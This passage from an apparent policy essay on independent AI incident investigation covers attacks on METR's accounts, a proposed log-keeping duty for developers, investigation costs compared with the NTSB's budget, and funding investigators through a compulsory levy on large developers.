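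Any investigator that holds such material will attract attackers. METR reports that thieves stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, someone systematically probed its public systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. An agency that stored the weights of several leading models would be a far more valuable target, which is a strong reason to leave weights with their developers whenever possible.

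Compulsory powers could also lead developers who fear an investigation to record less. Investigative powers therefore need to come with a duty to keep logs, just as airlines must carry flight recorders.

The cost would be modest for this industry. The OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days. At that rate, an investigation of 40 working days would use about $2.7 million worth, plus salaries. The whole NTSB, which also covers railways, ships and roads, has about 400 employees and received around $140 million in 2024. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each.

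Who controls the investigators' funding matters more than the amount. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it but considers pooled or government funding better. A compulsory levy on large developers would provide pooled funding and prevent any developer from withdrawing its share after an unwelcome finding.
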